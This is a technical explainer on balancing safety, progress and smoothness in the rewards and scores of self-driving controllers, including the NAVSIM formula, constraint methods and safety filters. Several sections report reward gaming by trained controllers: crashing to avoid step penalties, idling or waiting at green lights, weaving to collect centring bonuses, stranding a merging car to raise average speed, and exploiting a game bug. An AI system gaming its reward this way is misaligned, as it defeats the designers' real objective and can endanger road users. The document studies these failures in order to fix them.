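The car with the lowest collision speed in the comparison would look safest by that measure alone, but it averaged only 0.2 km/h. The weighted-sum reward produced the fastest car, but only 8% of its drives reached the goal without a collision. Wasif and colleagues used the same network and learning settings for every reward, and some rewards might have done better with settings tuned for them.

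*Optimal Reward Shaping* (Özkaya and Gauger, 2026), a study of simulated parking, describes how narrow the range of workable collision penalties can be. The car accepts crashes in return for slight progress if the penalty is too small, and becomes a "cautious coward" that freezes or manoeuvres well away from the parking space if it is too large. Özkaya and Gauger argue that the reward weights and the learning settings have to be set together. They tuned 14 numbers jointly, 11 of them from the reward, with a budget of 500 full training runs.

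Their reward also subtracts points for every time step, so that waiting always lowers the score. If a crash ends the drive, this can make crashing the better choice. Suppose a car loses 0.5 points per step and has 400 steps left. Driving on loses 200 points, so if the penalty for crashing is only 100, the car scores higher by crashing at once. A large J term on every step has the same effect.

A car can also get stuck at a standstill when driving would earn more reward. *CaRL* examined a popular CARLA reward called Roach, which adds up terms for speed, lane position and heading. A stationary car that is in the right place and facing the right way collects two of the three. The trained car's average driving score was 34 out of 100 when PPO adjusted the network after every 256 recorded steps. The score fell to 2 with 1,024 steps per adjustment, because on many routes the car never learned to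 drive. Larger batches average out more of the randomness in learning, which may make it harder for training to leave a mediocre solution.

Some of the Roach-trained cars also waited at green lights. A car earns reward for being stationary at a red light, and CARLA's lights stay red much longer than they stay green, so a car that waited through the green could soon earn that reward again. In most training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but the finished controllers still slowed down as they approached green lights.

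*CaRL* multiplies the reward for route progress by factors that fall below 1 for offences such as speeding or uncomfortable driving, instead of adding the terms together. A stationary car therefore earns nothing, whereas a sum would give it the full reward for smoothness. The product gives the car less guidance early on, and with batches of 256 steps the simpler reward scored 21, against 34 for Roach. Its score rose to 38 with batches of 1,024 steps, and to 64 with much larger batches and 300 million training steps.

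A planner made of hand-written rules still scored 73 on the same test, partly because it had information about the test scenarios that a real car would lack. *CaRL* doesn't settle how much smoothness is enough either. Its limits on uncomfortable motion are deliberately wide because nobody has measured what people find comfortable in CARLA's simulated cars, and the paper warns that the resulting driving might not be comfortable in a real car.

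People find the same scoring loopholes that training programs do. CARLA runs a public ranking that used to multiply a car's score by a constant factor below one for each driving offence. If that factor is 0.7 and a car commits one offence in every tenth of the route, finishing the route scores 2.8 out of 100, while stopping after three-tenths scores 10.3. Entrants noticed this and began ending their drives early. In March 2025, CARLA replaced the exponential formula with a linear one to remove the advantage.

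### Oscillating steering that still earns a fair return

In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to revise the reward for a controller that steers through bends in CARLA. They trained a first version for 1,000 episodes, gave summaries of its drives to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and asked it what was wrong and how to change the reward. A human checked the advice before they retrained the controller. They went through this cycle three times.

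GPT-5.2 first recommended a weight of 0.80 on smoothness and only 0.25 on progress. The team also added penalties for oscillation and for abrupt changes in the steering rate, and squared the lane deviation. The retrained car no longer completed any drive successfully. GPT-5.2 concluded that the new penalties outweighed everything else and encouraged the car to make little progress or leave the road early.

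It then cut the smoothness weight to 0.25 and raised the progress weight to 0.80, and the team capped each penalty. The car drove further, but it steered back and forth through bends until it drifted off the sharper or longer ones. Judging from the logs, GPT-5.2 thought the car was earning a decent return from progress and survival whether or not it steered well.

The last revision weighted smoothness at 0.45 and progress at 0.55. It also multiplied the progress reward by a factor that shrinks as lane and heading errors grow, so that progress with poor tracking earned little. The table gives the results over the final 200 training episodes.

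| Reward | Smoothness weight | Median lane error | Oscillation rate in bends | Median steps spent in bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not given | 0.078 | 43.2% | 113 |
| First revision | 0.80 | 0.073 | 49.2% | 99 |
| Second revision | 0.25 | 0.077 | 47.6% | 135.5 |
| Third revision | 0.45 | 0.063 | 45.3% | 160 |

Oscillation fell slightly when the smoothness weight dropped from 0.80 to 0.25, although lowering that weight alone should increase oscillation. The team also changed several other parts of the reward, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one weight. The third revision tracked the lane best and spent the longest in bends, which supports tying the progress reward to tracking.

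It did not eliminate the wobble, however. The oscillation rate appears to be the share of steps in bends at which the steering changes sign. A controller that chose left or right at random at every step would score 50%, not much more than the best version's 45.3%. The original reward has the lowest rate in the table, but by the end of training its car was spending only 21.5 steps in bends per episode. Azarafza and colleagues attribute its late improvement in smoothness to this lack of driving.

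A lane-centring term can cause wobble. The Learn-to-Race documentation describes a bonus for every time step in which the car is near the centre of the track and has moved forward. With this bonus, the car completed its first lap after fewer training episodes, but it learned to zigzag. The documentation suggests that it did so to slow down and collect more bonuses. A car that weaves at 30 degrees to either side of the track direction needs 15% more steps to cover the same stretch than a car driving straight at the same speed, so it collects 15% more bonuses. A wobble penalty should help here if it outweighs the extra bonuses.

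### Earlier research on misweighted rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing an epidemic, playing a video game and giving insulin. They trained controllers on these rewards and checked whether more capable controllers did worse on the true objective they had defined for each task.

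Four of the nine rewards had the right terms but the wrong weights, and only one of these was harmful, according to the paper's summary. Four others measured something different from the true objective, and three of them were harmful. The ninth covered only part of the road and was also harmful. A wrong weight therefore seems less dangerous than a wrong or missing quantity, though nine cases are too few to be sure.

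Wrong weights also had uneven effects. In traffic, too small a penalty on acceleration did no harm, but too small a penalty on lane changes did. In the video game, the faulty reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. The summary lists this reward as harmless, but the paper also reports that longer training on it first raised the true score and then lowered it. An engineer who checks a controller halfway through training could miss such a decline.

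In the best-known example, a car is waiting to join a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, but the faulty reward was for high average speed. Suppose 19 cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and one is stopped on the slip road. The average speed is 19 if that car stays there, but drops to 18 if it joins and everyone slows to 18. Controllers with small networks let the car join. Those with larger networks kept it on the slip road, which raised the average speed but stranded its passengers. The behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, as it did in four of the five harmful cases, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning.

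In most of the tasks, the faulty reward was clearly and positively correlated with the true objective, even in cases where training on the reward did harm. Therefore, although lane deviation correlated with people's ratings in the study by Jahangirova and colleagues, a controller trained to reduce lane deviation may still drive badly.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad controllers automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

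### Telling a wrong weight from a missing term or a simulator flaw

When a trained controller weaves down a straight road, an engineer can find out why by comparing its penalty with that of a plain PID controller that drives the same road in the training simulator without weaving.

If the weaving drive has the higher penalty, smooth driving already scores better, and training has failed to find it. The cause is then more likely to be the learning settings or a training reward that doesn't match the penalty. Gill's early attempts with PPO failed in this way, since their official scores were worse than that of the network they started from.

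If the weaving drive has the lower penalty, the next step is to try other values of λ on the saved D and W, which requires no retraining. If a larger λ gives the weaving drive the higher penalty and still ranks the obvious pairs of drives correctly, the original weight was probably wrong. Retraining with the new value should lower W and raise D somewhat.

When the penalty lacks a term, changing the weight replaces one fault with another. In the study by Azarafza and colleagues, the car made too little progress with a high smoothness weight and oscillated with a low one, until progress depended on tracking. The penalty also needs another term if J keeps falling during training while average speed, route completion or the gap to other vehicles gets worse. The engineer can see this only by logging such quantities from the start, even though the reward doesn't use them.

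A controller that exploits a simulator flaw has a low penalty, and its driving may look excellent until something changes that shouldn't matter. A good test is to rerun the same controller with new random numbers, a different time step or a little more delay. The stored commands from Gill's search would probably lose their advantage with new random numbers. Checking extreme cases also helps. In the video game that Pan and colleagues used, some controllers exploited a bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level, where it met the reward's criteria by surviving indefinitely without firing a shot.

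Simulators are often least reliable at reproducing wobble. comma.ai acknowledged that an earlier simulator, similar in design to the one in its contest, did not reproduce fast oscillations correctly. Drivers usually switch openpilot off when the car starts to oscillate, so the training data contained few examples of oscillation. The contest's simulator also limits how much sideways acceleration can change in one step, as Gill notes in *Physics Go Brrr* (2026). The limit of 0.5 metres per second squared keeps jerk at or below 5 metres per second cubed, however sharply the controller steers.

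Changing the weight can hide a flaw in the model of the car without fixing it. Before training a network, Gill asked ChatGPT to write a controller for the contest that would plan ahead using a model of the car. Each of five versions assumed that a steering command adds to the car's sideways acceleration, which is wrong for this simulator. Each time the car oscillated, ChatGPT raised the smoothing weight and slowed the steering adjustments but left the faulty model unchanged.

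## Separating safety from smoothness

When no value of λ produces good driving, the designer can stop trading deviation against wobble. The smallest change is to keep both quantities but make one a hard limit. Larger changes are to combine the terms differently, let a second program override the controller, or build smoothness into the controller instead of the penalty.

### Setting a distance instead of a weight

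Instead of minimising D + λW, the designer can minimise W among the drives that keep D below a limit. The usual way to solve this adds the limit to the objective with a price μ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

$$W + \mu\,(D - D_{\max})$$

The right multiplier μ is just high enough to make the controller meet the limit. Dividing the objective by μ gives D + W/μ minus a constant, so the same controller minimises the original penalty with λ = 1/μ. The multiplier is also how much wobble would fall per unit of extra D allowed.

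The simple car gives a worked example. Suppose gusts hit it once every ten seconds on average, from either side at random, and each gives it a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second. Averaging the earlier formulas for a single gust over time gives a mean square deviation of 0.0375/ω³ and a mean square jerk of 0.0375ω³. If D and W now stand for these averages, multiplying them removes ω:

$$W = \frac{0.0014}{D}, \qquad \mu = -\frac{dW}{dD} = \frac{0.0014}{D^2}$$

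A designer who allows a root-mean-square deviation of 0.2 metres sets D_max to 0.04. The Lagrange multiplier on this limit is then 0.88, so λ is 1.14. The table gives the results for other distances.

| Allowed deviation (m, root mean square) | λ (s⁶) | Mean square jerk (m²/s⁶) | Longest tolerable delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.8 | 0.016 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 1.14 | 0.035 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
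| 0.05 | 0.0044 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The designer can justify a limit of 0.2 metres from the width of the lane, but would find it much harder to justify a λ of 1.14 that way. The limit also keeps its meaning when conditions change. If the gusts become twice as strong, a controller with λ fixed at 1.14 deviates twice as far, by 0.4 metres. To keep the limit at 0.2 metres, the designer has to lower λ to 0.071.

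For a neural network, nobody knows in advance what weight on deviation will bring D to the limit. A common approach is to adjust the weight during training, raising it while D is above the limit and lowering it while D is below. If the weight keeps rising and D still doesn't reach the limit, that controller may be unable to meet it.

When the trade-off curve isn't convex, the best controller under a limit on D may not be the best under any weight. Of the three controllers compared earlier, the middle one has the least wobble among those with D below 7, but no value of λ gives it the best score.

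A limit on average deviation still lets the car cross the line occasionally. Limiting |e| at every moment prevents this, for instance to 0.85 metres for a 1.8-metre car in a 3.5-metre lane. Each moment then has its own weight on deviation, which is zero whenever the limit isn't affecting the steering, so no single λ reproduces the result. As with time outside the lane, a car that drives steadily 0.8 metres to one side gets a perfect score.

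But that car has almost no room left. If the same gust pushes it outward, it crosses the limit after a tenth of a second. With a steering delay of 0.3 seconds, it drifts 15 centimetres before the wheels respond, so no command can keep it within the limit. A planner that solves the constrained problem then has no solution and needs a fallback, such as braking or steering back as hard as the tyres allow. The designer can make this rarer by setting the limit well inside the lane markings.

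Many designers instead let the controller exceed the limit with a penalty, which means choosing a weight again. In the random-gust example, suppose the controller minimises wobble plus ρ times any excess of D over 0.04. Any ρ above 0.88 keeps the car at the limit, while a ρ of 0.5 lets the deviation grow to 0.23 metres. With gusts twice as strong, that threshold rises to 14, and a ρ of 1, which used to be enough, allows 0.39 metres. The designer therefore has to choose ρ for the worst conditions the car will meet.

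### Scores that multiply or take the worst value

A hard limit handles deviation, but the score also has to deal with crashes. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a widely used benchmark that multiplies by safety factors before it considers comfort. A driving program receives sensor data from a real recorded drive and plans a path for the next four seconds. The simulator moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

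$$NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. Otherwise both are normally 1. TTC is 1 if the time to collision never falls below a minimum. EP measures progress, and C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits. Comfort can change the score by at most a sixth, and only when the car has neither crashed nor left the road.

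For example, one of the benchmark's baselines drives straight ahead at constant speed, so it has no wobble and a comfort score of 100%, but it leaves the drivable area in 42% of the test scenes. Its NAVSIM score is about 21 out of 100, whereas a plain average of its five subscores would be 59.

Another option is to use the worst subscore as the total. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024), in *LSM*, do this for software that detects lane markings. They rejected a weighted sum because one high subscore could make an unsafe result look acceptable. In one test case, a car travelling at 27.8 metres per second detects the lane's position almost perfectly, but detects the left marking for only 30 metres. If the lane ended there, emergency braking would still leave the car moving at 17.9 metres per second. The detection-range subscore is therefore 0, and so is the total. The lateral accuracy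 subscore is about 0.98, so averaging the two subscores would have given 0.49.

The table compares the three methods on two invented drives. In one, the car drives smoothly into a cyclist. In the other, it swerves harshly at the last moment and misses the cyclist.

| | Smooth collision | Harsh swerve |
|---|---|---|
| No collision (NC) | 0 | 1 |
| On the road (DAC) | 1 | 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 | 0 |
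| Progress (EP) | 1 | 1 |
| Comfort (C) | 1 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| NAVSIM score | 0 | 0.42 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |

Only the NAVSIM formula ranks the swerve higher. Taking the minimum fails because these subscores are mostly pass or fail, so discomfort counts as much as a collision. Gamerdinger and colleagues reduce this problem by using graded subscores. A lateral error that leaves the car safely within its lane cannot lower the score below 0.8. Lower scores are reserved for possible crashes and depend on impact speed.

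The NAVSIM formula can still score a crash above a drive without one, because hitting a static object sets NC to 0.5, while hitting a road user sets it to 0. A car that hits a barrier but passes the other tests with full progress scores 0.5. A car that brakes hard enough to fail the comfort test and makes less than a fifth of the possible progress scores below 0.5, even though it hits nothing. The designer should include such a pair among the drives whose ranking is obvious.

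Averaging the benchmark's scores over scenes also reintroduces a weighting between safety and comfort. A crash in a scene that would otherwise have scored 1 lowers the total by as much as failing the comfort test in six such scenes. Gamerdinger and colleagues similarly average over time. One lane detector scored 0.56 on a ten-second motorway drive despite scoring 0 in some frames. On their scale, 0.56 means a low probability of minor injuries. A results table should therefore give the number of zeros next to the average.

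*NAVSIM* takes its weights of 5, 5 and 2 from an earlier planning competition, and reports that equal weights would have left the top three entries in its 2024 contest unchanged. *ReactDrive* (2026) still uses the same weights. A second version of NAVSIM adds lane keeping with a weight of 2 and has two comfort terms, also weighted 2 each. These weights fix the trade-off between lane keeping and comfort, though a crash still overrides both.

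### How well the NAVSIM score predicts driving

*S2Planner* (2026) points out that a driving program plans only once per NAVSIM scene, so the score does not measure how it would drive over a long route in traffic that responds to it.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in CARLA. For the eight driving programs with complete results, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The collision subscore alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive results, against 0.83 for the progress subscore. The collision subscores differed little, ranging from 97.8 to 99.5. The comfort subscores were all at least 99.9, so comfort had almost no effect on the NAVSIM ranking.

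A program called SafeDrive had the best collision, off-road and time-to-collision subscores of the eight, but came only fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also write that the version of the test they used reports slow driving separately. Eight programs are too few to establish how much caution lowers a program's score. The results do suggest that multiplying by safety factors keeps bad drives from scoring well but does little to rank programs that rarely crash.

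### DriveSafer and the zero-score drives

In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) tried to reduce the number of NAVSIM scenes that scored zero. They started from DiffusionDrive, a neural network that generates several possible paths and picks one. They added training penalties for leaving the road, getting too close to other road users and excessive jerk. While driving, the program also creates variations on its preferred path with small changes in heading, speed and sideways position, checks them against a map and the predicted movements of other road users, and takes the safest.

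The number of zero-score drives fell 48%, from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. The average score rose only from 88.1 to 90.3, which shows that the number of worst failures can drop sharply with little change in the average.

Almost all of the improvement came from staying on the road. Off-road failures fell from 448 to 154. Subtracting these from the totals shows that other zero-score drives fell 9%, from 205 to 186. The collision subscore rose from 98.2 to 98.3, and the time-to-collision subscore fell slightly. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method prevents collisions.

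The off-road result also depends on an accurate map and on locating the car correctly within its lane. NAVSIM itself uses a map to check whether the car has left the road, so a program that checks its paths against the map has a large advantage on that part of the test. Sural and Rajkumar have not yet tried the method on a real car. Each of the three training penalties has a weight, so the designer still has to balance jerk against safety during training.

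### A monitor that can overrule the controller

A safety filter is a separate program that checks each command before it reaches the wheels and changes it if the car is about to enter a dangerous state. The designer can then tune the controller mainly for smoothness and rely on the filter to keep the car out of dangerous states.

Xu and Peng (2018), in *Safeguard Protected Preview Lane Keeping Control for Automated Vehicles*, built one for lane keeping. Peng had also worked on the magnet-guided Toyota in the early 1990s. Xu and Peng argue that smoothness matters more while the car is near its line, and safety more as the error grows, which a fixed weight doesn't capture. Their filter combines the car's offset and heading error into a number h, which is 1 on the line and 0 at the boundary of the permitted zone. If we ignore the heading and a small allowance for delay, the rule is

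$$h = 1 - \left(\frac{e}{e_{\max}}\right)^2, \qquad h' \ge -\gamma h$$

The closer the car is to the boundary, the more slowly it may drift towards it. With e_max at 0.3 metres and γ at 4, the values used in the simulation, the car may drift outwards at up to 0.9 metres per second when it is 0.15 metres off the line. At 0.25 metres the limit is 0.22 metres per second, and at 0.29 metres it is 0.04. Every 0.04 seconds, the filter calculates which steering angles satisfy this rule and adjusts the controller's command only if it is not one of them.

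Xu and Peng tested the filter on a hybrid Lincoln at the University of Michigan's test track, at up to about 60 kilometres per hour. The car strayed up to 42 centimetres from the line under a basic controller that reacted only to current errors, but stayed within 30 centimetres when the filter was set to that limit. A better controller that accounted for the road ahead kept the car within 14 centimetres, so the filter did not intervene until the team tightened the limit to 10 centimetres. The car stayed within that limit too.

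This is good evidence that a simple filter can enforce a distance limit on a real car, at least on one track, but it doesn't show that the ride stays smooth. In a simulated bend, the filter turned the front wheels two degrees further than the controller had commanded, or about 32 degrees at the steering wheel. The filter's calculation also relies on a model of the car's mass and tyres that holds only in gentle cornering. Where the track had no usable lane markings, the team supplied the line from precise satellite positioning. If the estimate of the lane were wrong, the filter would keep the car close to the wrong line.

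A lane-keeping filter can also prevent a necessary manoeuvre. A 30-centimetre limit would block the two-metre swerve round a stationary obstacle unless the planner first moved the line. A filter for driving in traffic therefore needs a broader definition of failure than distance from the line.

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025), a study of human drivers in a racing simulator, defines failure as leaving the track or touching another car. Its filter estimates whether failure is still avoidable. A car approaching a hairpin far too fast is still on the track, but no braking or steering will keep it there, so the filter has to act earlier. For each situation, a neural network estimates how close the car would come to the track edge or another car under the best possible driving. If that distance is V, the filter allows only actions that keep the next value at or above γV, and picks the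 one closest to what the driver did. For example, if V is 2 metres and γ is 0.9, the next value must be at least 1.8 metres.

The team compared this gradual filter with a last-moment filter, which does nothing until V reaches zero and then takes over completely. Eighty-three people drove a simulated BMW at Silverstone for five minutes without help. They then drove for ten minutes with the gradual filter, the last-moment filter or no filter, and for another five without help.

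Drivers with the gradual filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers. The improvement came from staying on the track, since collisions did not differ significantly between the two groups. Oh and colleagues suggest one reason for the lack of a significant difference in collisions is that they trained the filter without assuming that opponents might cause a crash on purpose. That assumption would have made overtaking impossible.

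The two filters did not differ significantly in failures, but they did in smoothness. The gradual filter intervened during 30% of the driving time, compared with 20% for the other, but made smaller changes and caused less jerk. Its jerk did not differ significantly from that of unassisted driving. Drivers also felt more in control with it. Intervening early and gently therefore seems better than waiting for the last moment, though it requires choosing another number, γ, which sets how early the filter acts.

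Oh and colleagues trained the filter in the simulator for more than three weeks, so they didn't have to write down a model of the car. The training covered one car on one track, in ideal weather without wind, and the team doesn't claim a formal safety guarantee for the filter. They also warn that drivers may come to rely on such a filter. A controller trained with a filter switched on could also come to depend on it, so an engineer should log how often the filter intervenes and test the controller without it.

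### Smoothing the controller directly

A filter intervenes when the car is in danger, but a controller can wobble constantly without triggering it. Designers can reduce that wobble by changing how the controller learns or carries out its commands, so the reward needs no wobble term.

*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) changes only the training. The network has an extra output that predicts the next command from the previous situation. Training penalises the difference between this prediction and the actual command, which discourages the network from overreacting to small random differences in what happens next. A steady turn into a bend is predictable, so this term should penalise it much less than a tremor. The method also penalises changes in the rate at which the command changes, an idea from Lee, Cao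 and colleagues that distinguishes a zigzag from a steady turn.

On six simulated control tasks, the frequency-based smoothness score Sm fell by an average of 43% with the learning algorithm PPO and 28% with another, SAC. In a separate robot-arm task, the average distance from the target also fell, from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. On a task that needed quick reactions, a simulated hopping robot trained with PPO received about 7% less reward, which Kwak and Hwang attribute to too much smoothing. None of the tasks involved driving, and the method has three weights of its own. Its advantage is that the reward can describe only the driving goal, so engineers can use it to compare controllers without the smoothing term affecting the result.

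*Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* also changes how the car carries out commands. The controller holds each one for three time steps, and the training method accounts for this when it estimates future reward. A small training penalty on the difference between successive commands reduces the jumps between them.

The paper tested the method in CARLA on a narrow road where the car had to overtake two other vehicles. An episode ended when the car left the lane or hit something. The table compares the new method with a controller without smoothing and four other methods meant to produce smoother control, with the other vehicles moving at 5 metres per second.

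| Method | Steering jitter | Left the lane | Collided | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.007 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| L2C2 | 0.009 | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| ActionChunk | 0.102 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| SmODE | 0.007 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| LipsNet++ | 0.012 | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| New method | 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The paper attributes the lane departures to steering oscillation. In a narrow lane, rapid steering corrections make the car sway until it crosses the boundary. If so, wobble is sometimes a direct safety problem as well as a comfort problem. The controller with the most jitter did leave the lane most often. But SmODE had the same jitter as the unsmoothed controller and never left the lane, and most of the failures in the table were collisions.

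Tests of the method's separate parts are better evidence. Adding only the penalty on successive commands raised the success rate from 0% to 60%, and holding commands alone raised it to 50%, so smoothing helped the car complete the manoeuvre. But changing only the reward estimates raised it to 65%, so some of the benefit came from better learning. The experiment doesn't measure how many departures oscillation caused.

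Holding commands also delays the car's response. At 25 steps per second, the rate in the paper's braking test, holding each command for three steps instead of one adds about 0.04 seconds of delay on average. In the simple car, increasing the delay from 0.3 to 0.34 seconds roughly doubles the smallest stable λ, from 0.035 to 0.075. According to the paper, a fixed holding time may also limit how well a controller adapts when something changes abruptly before the next command.
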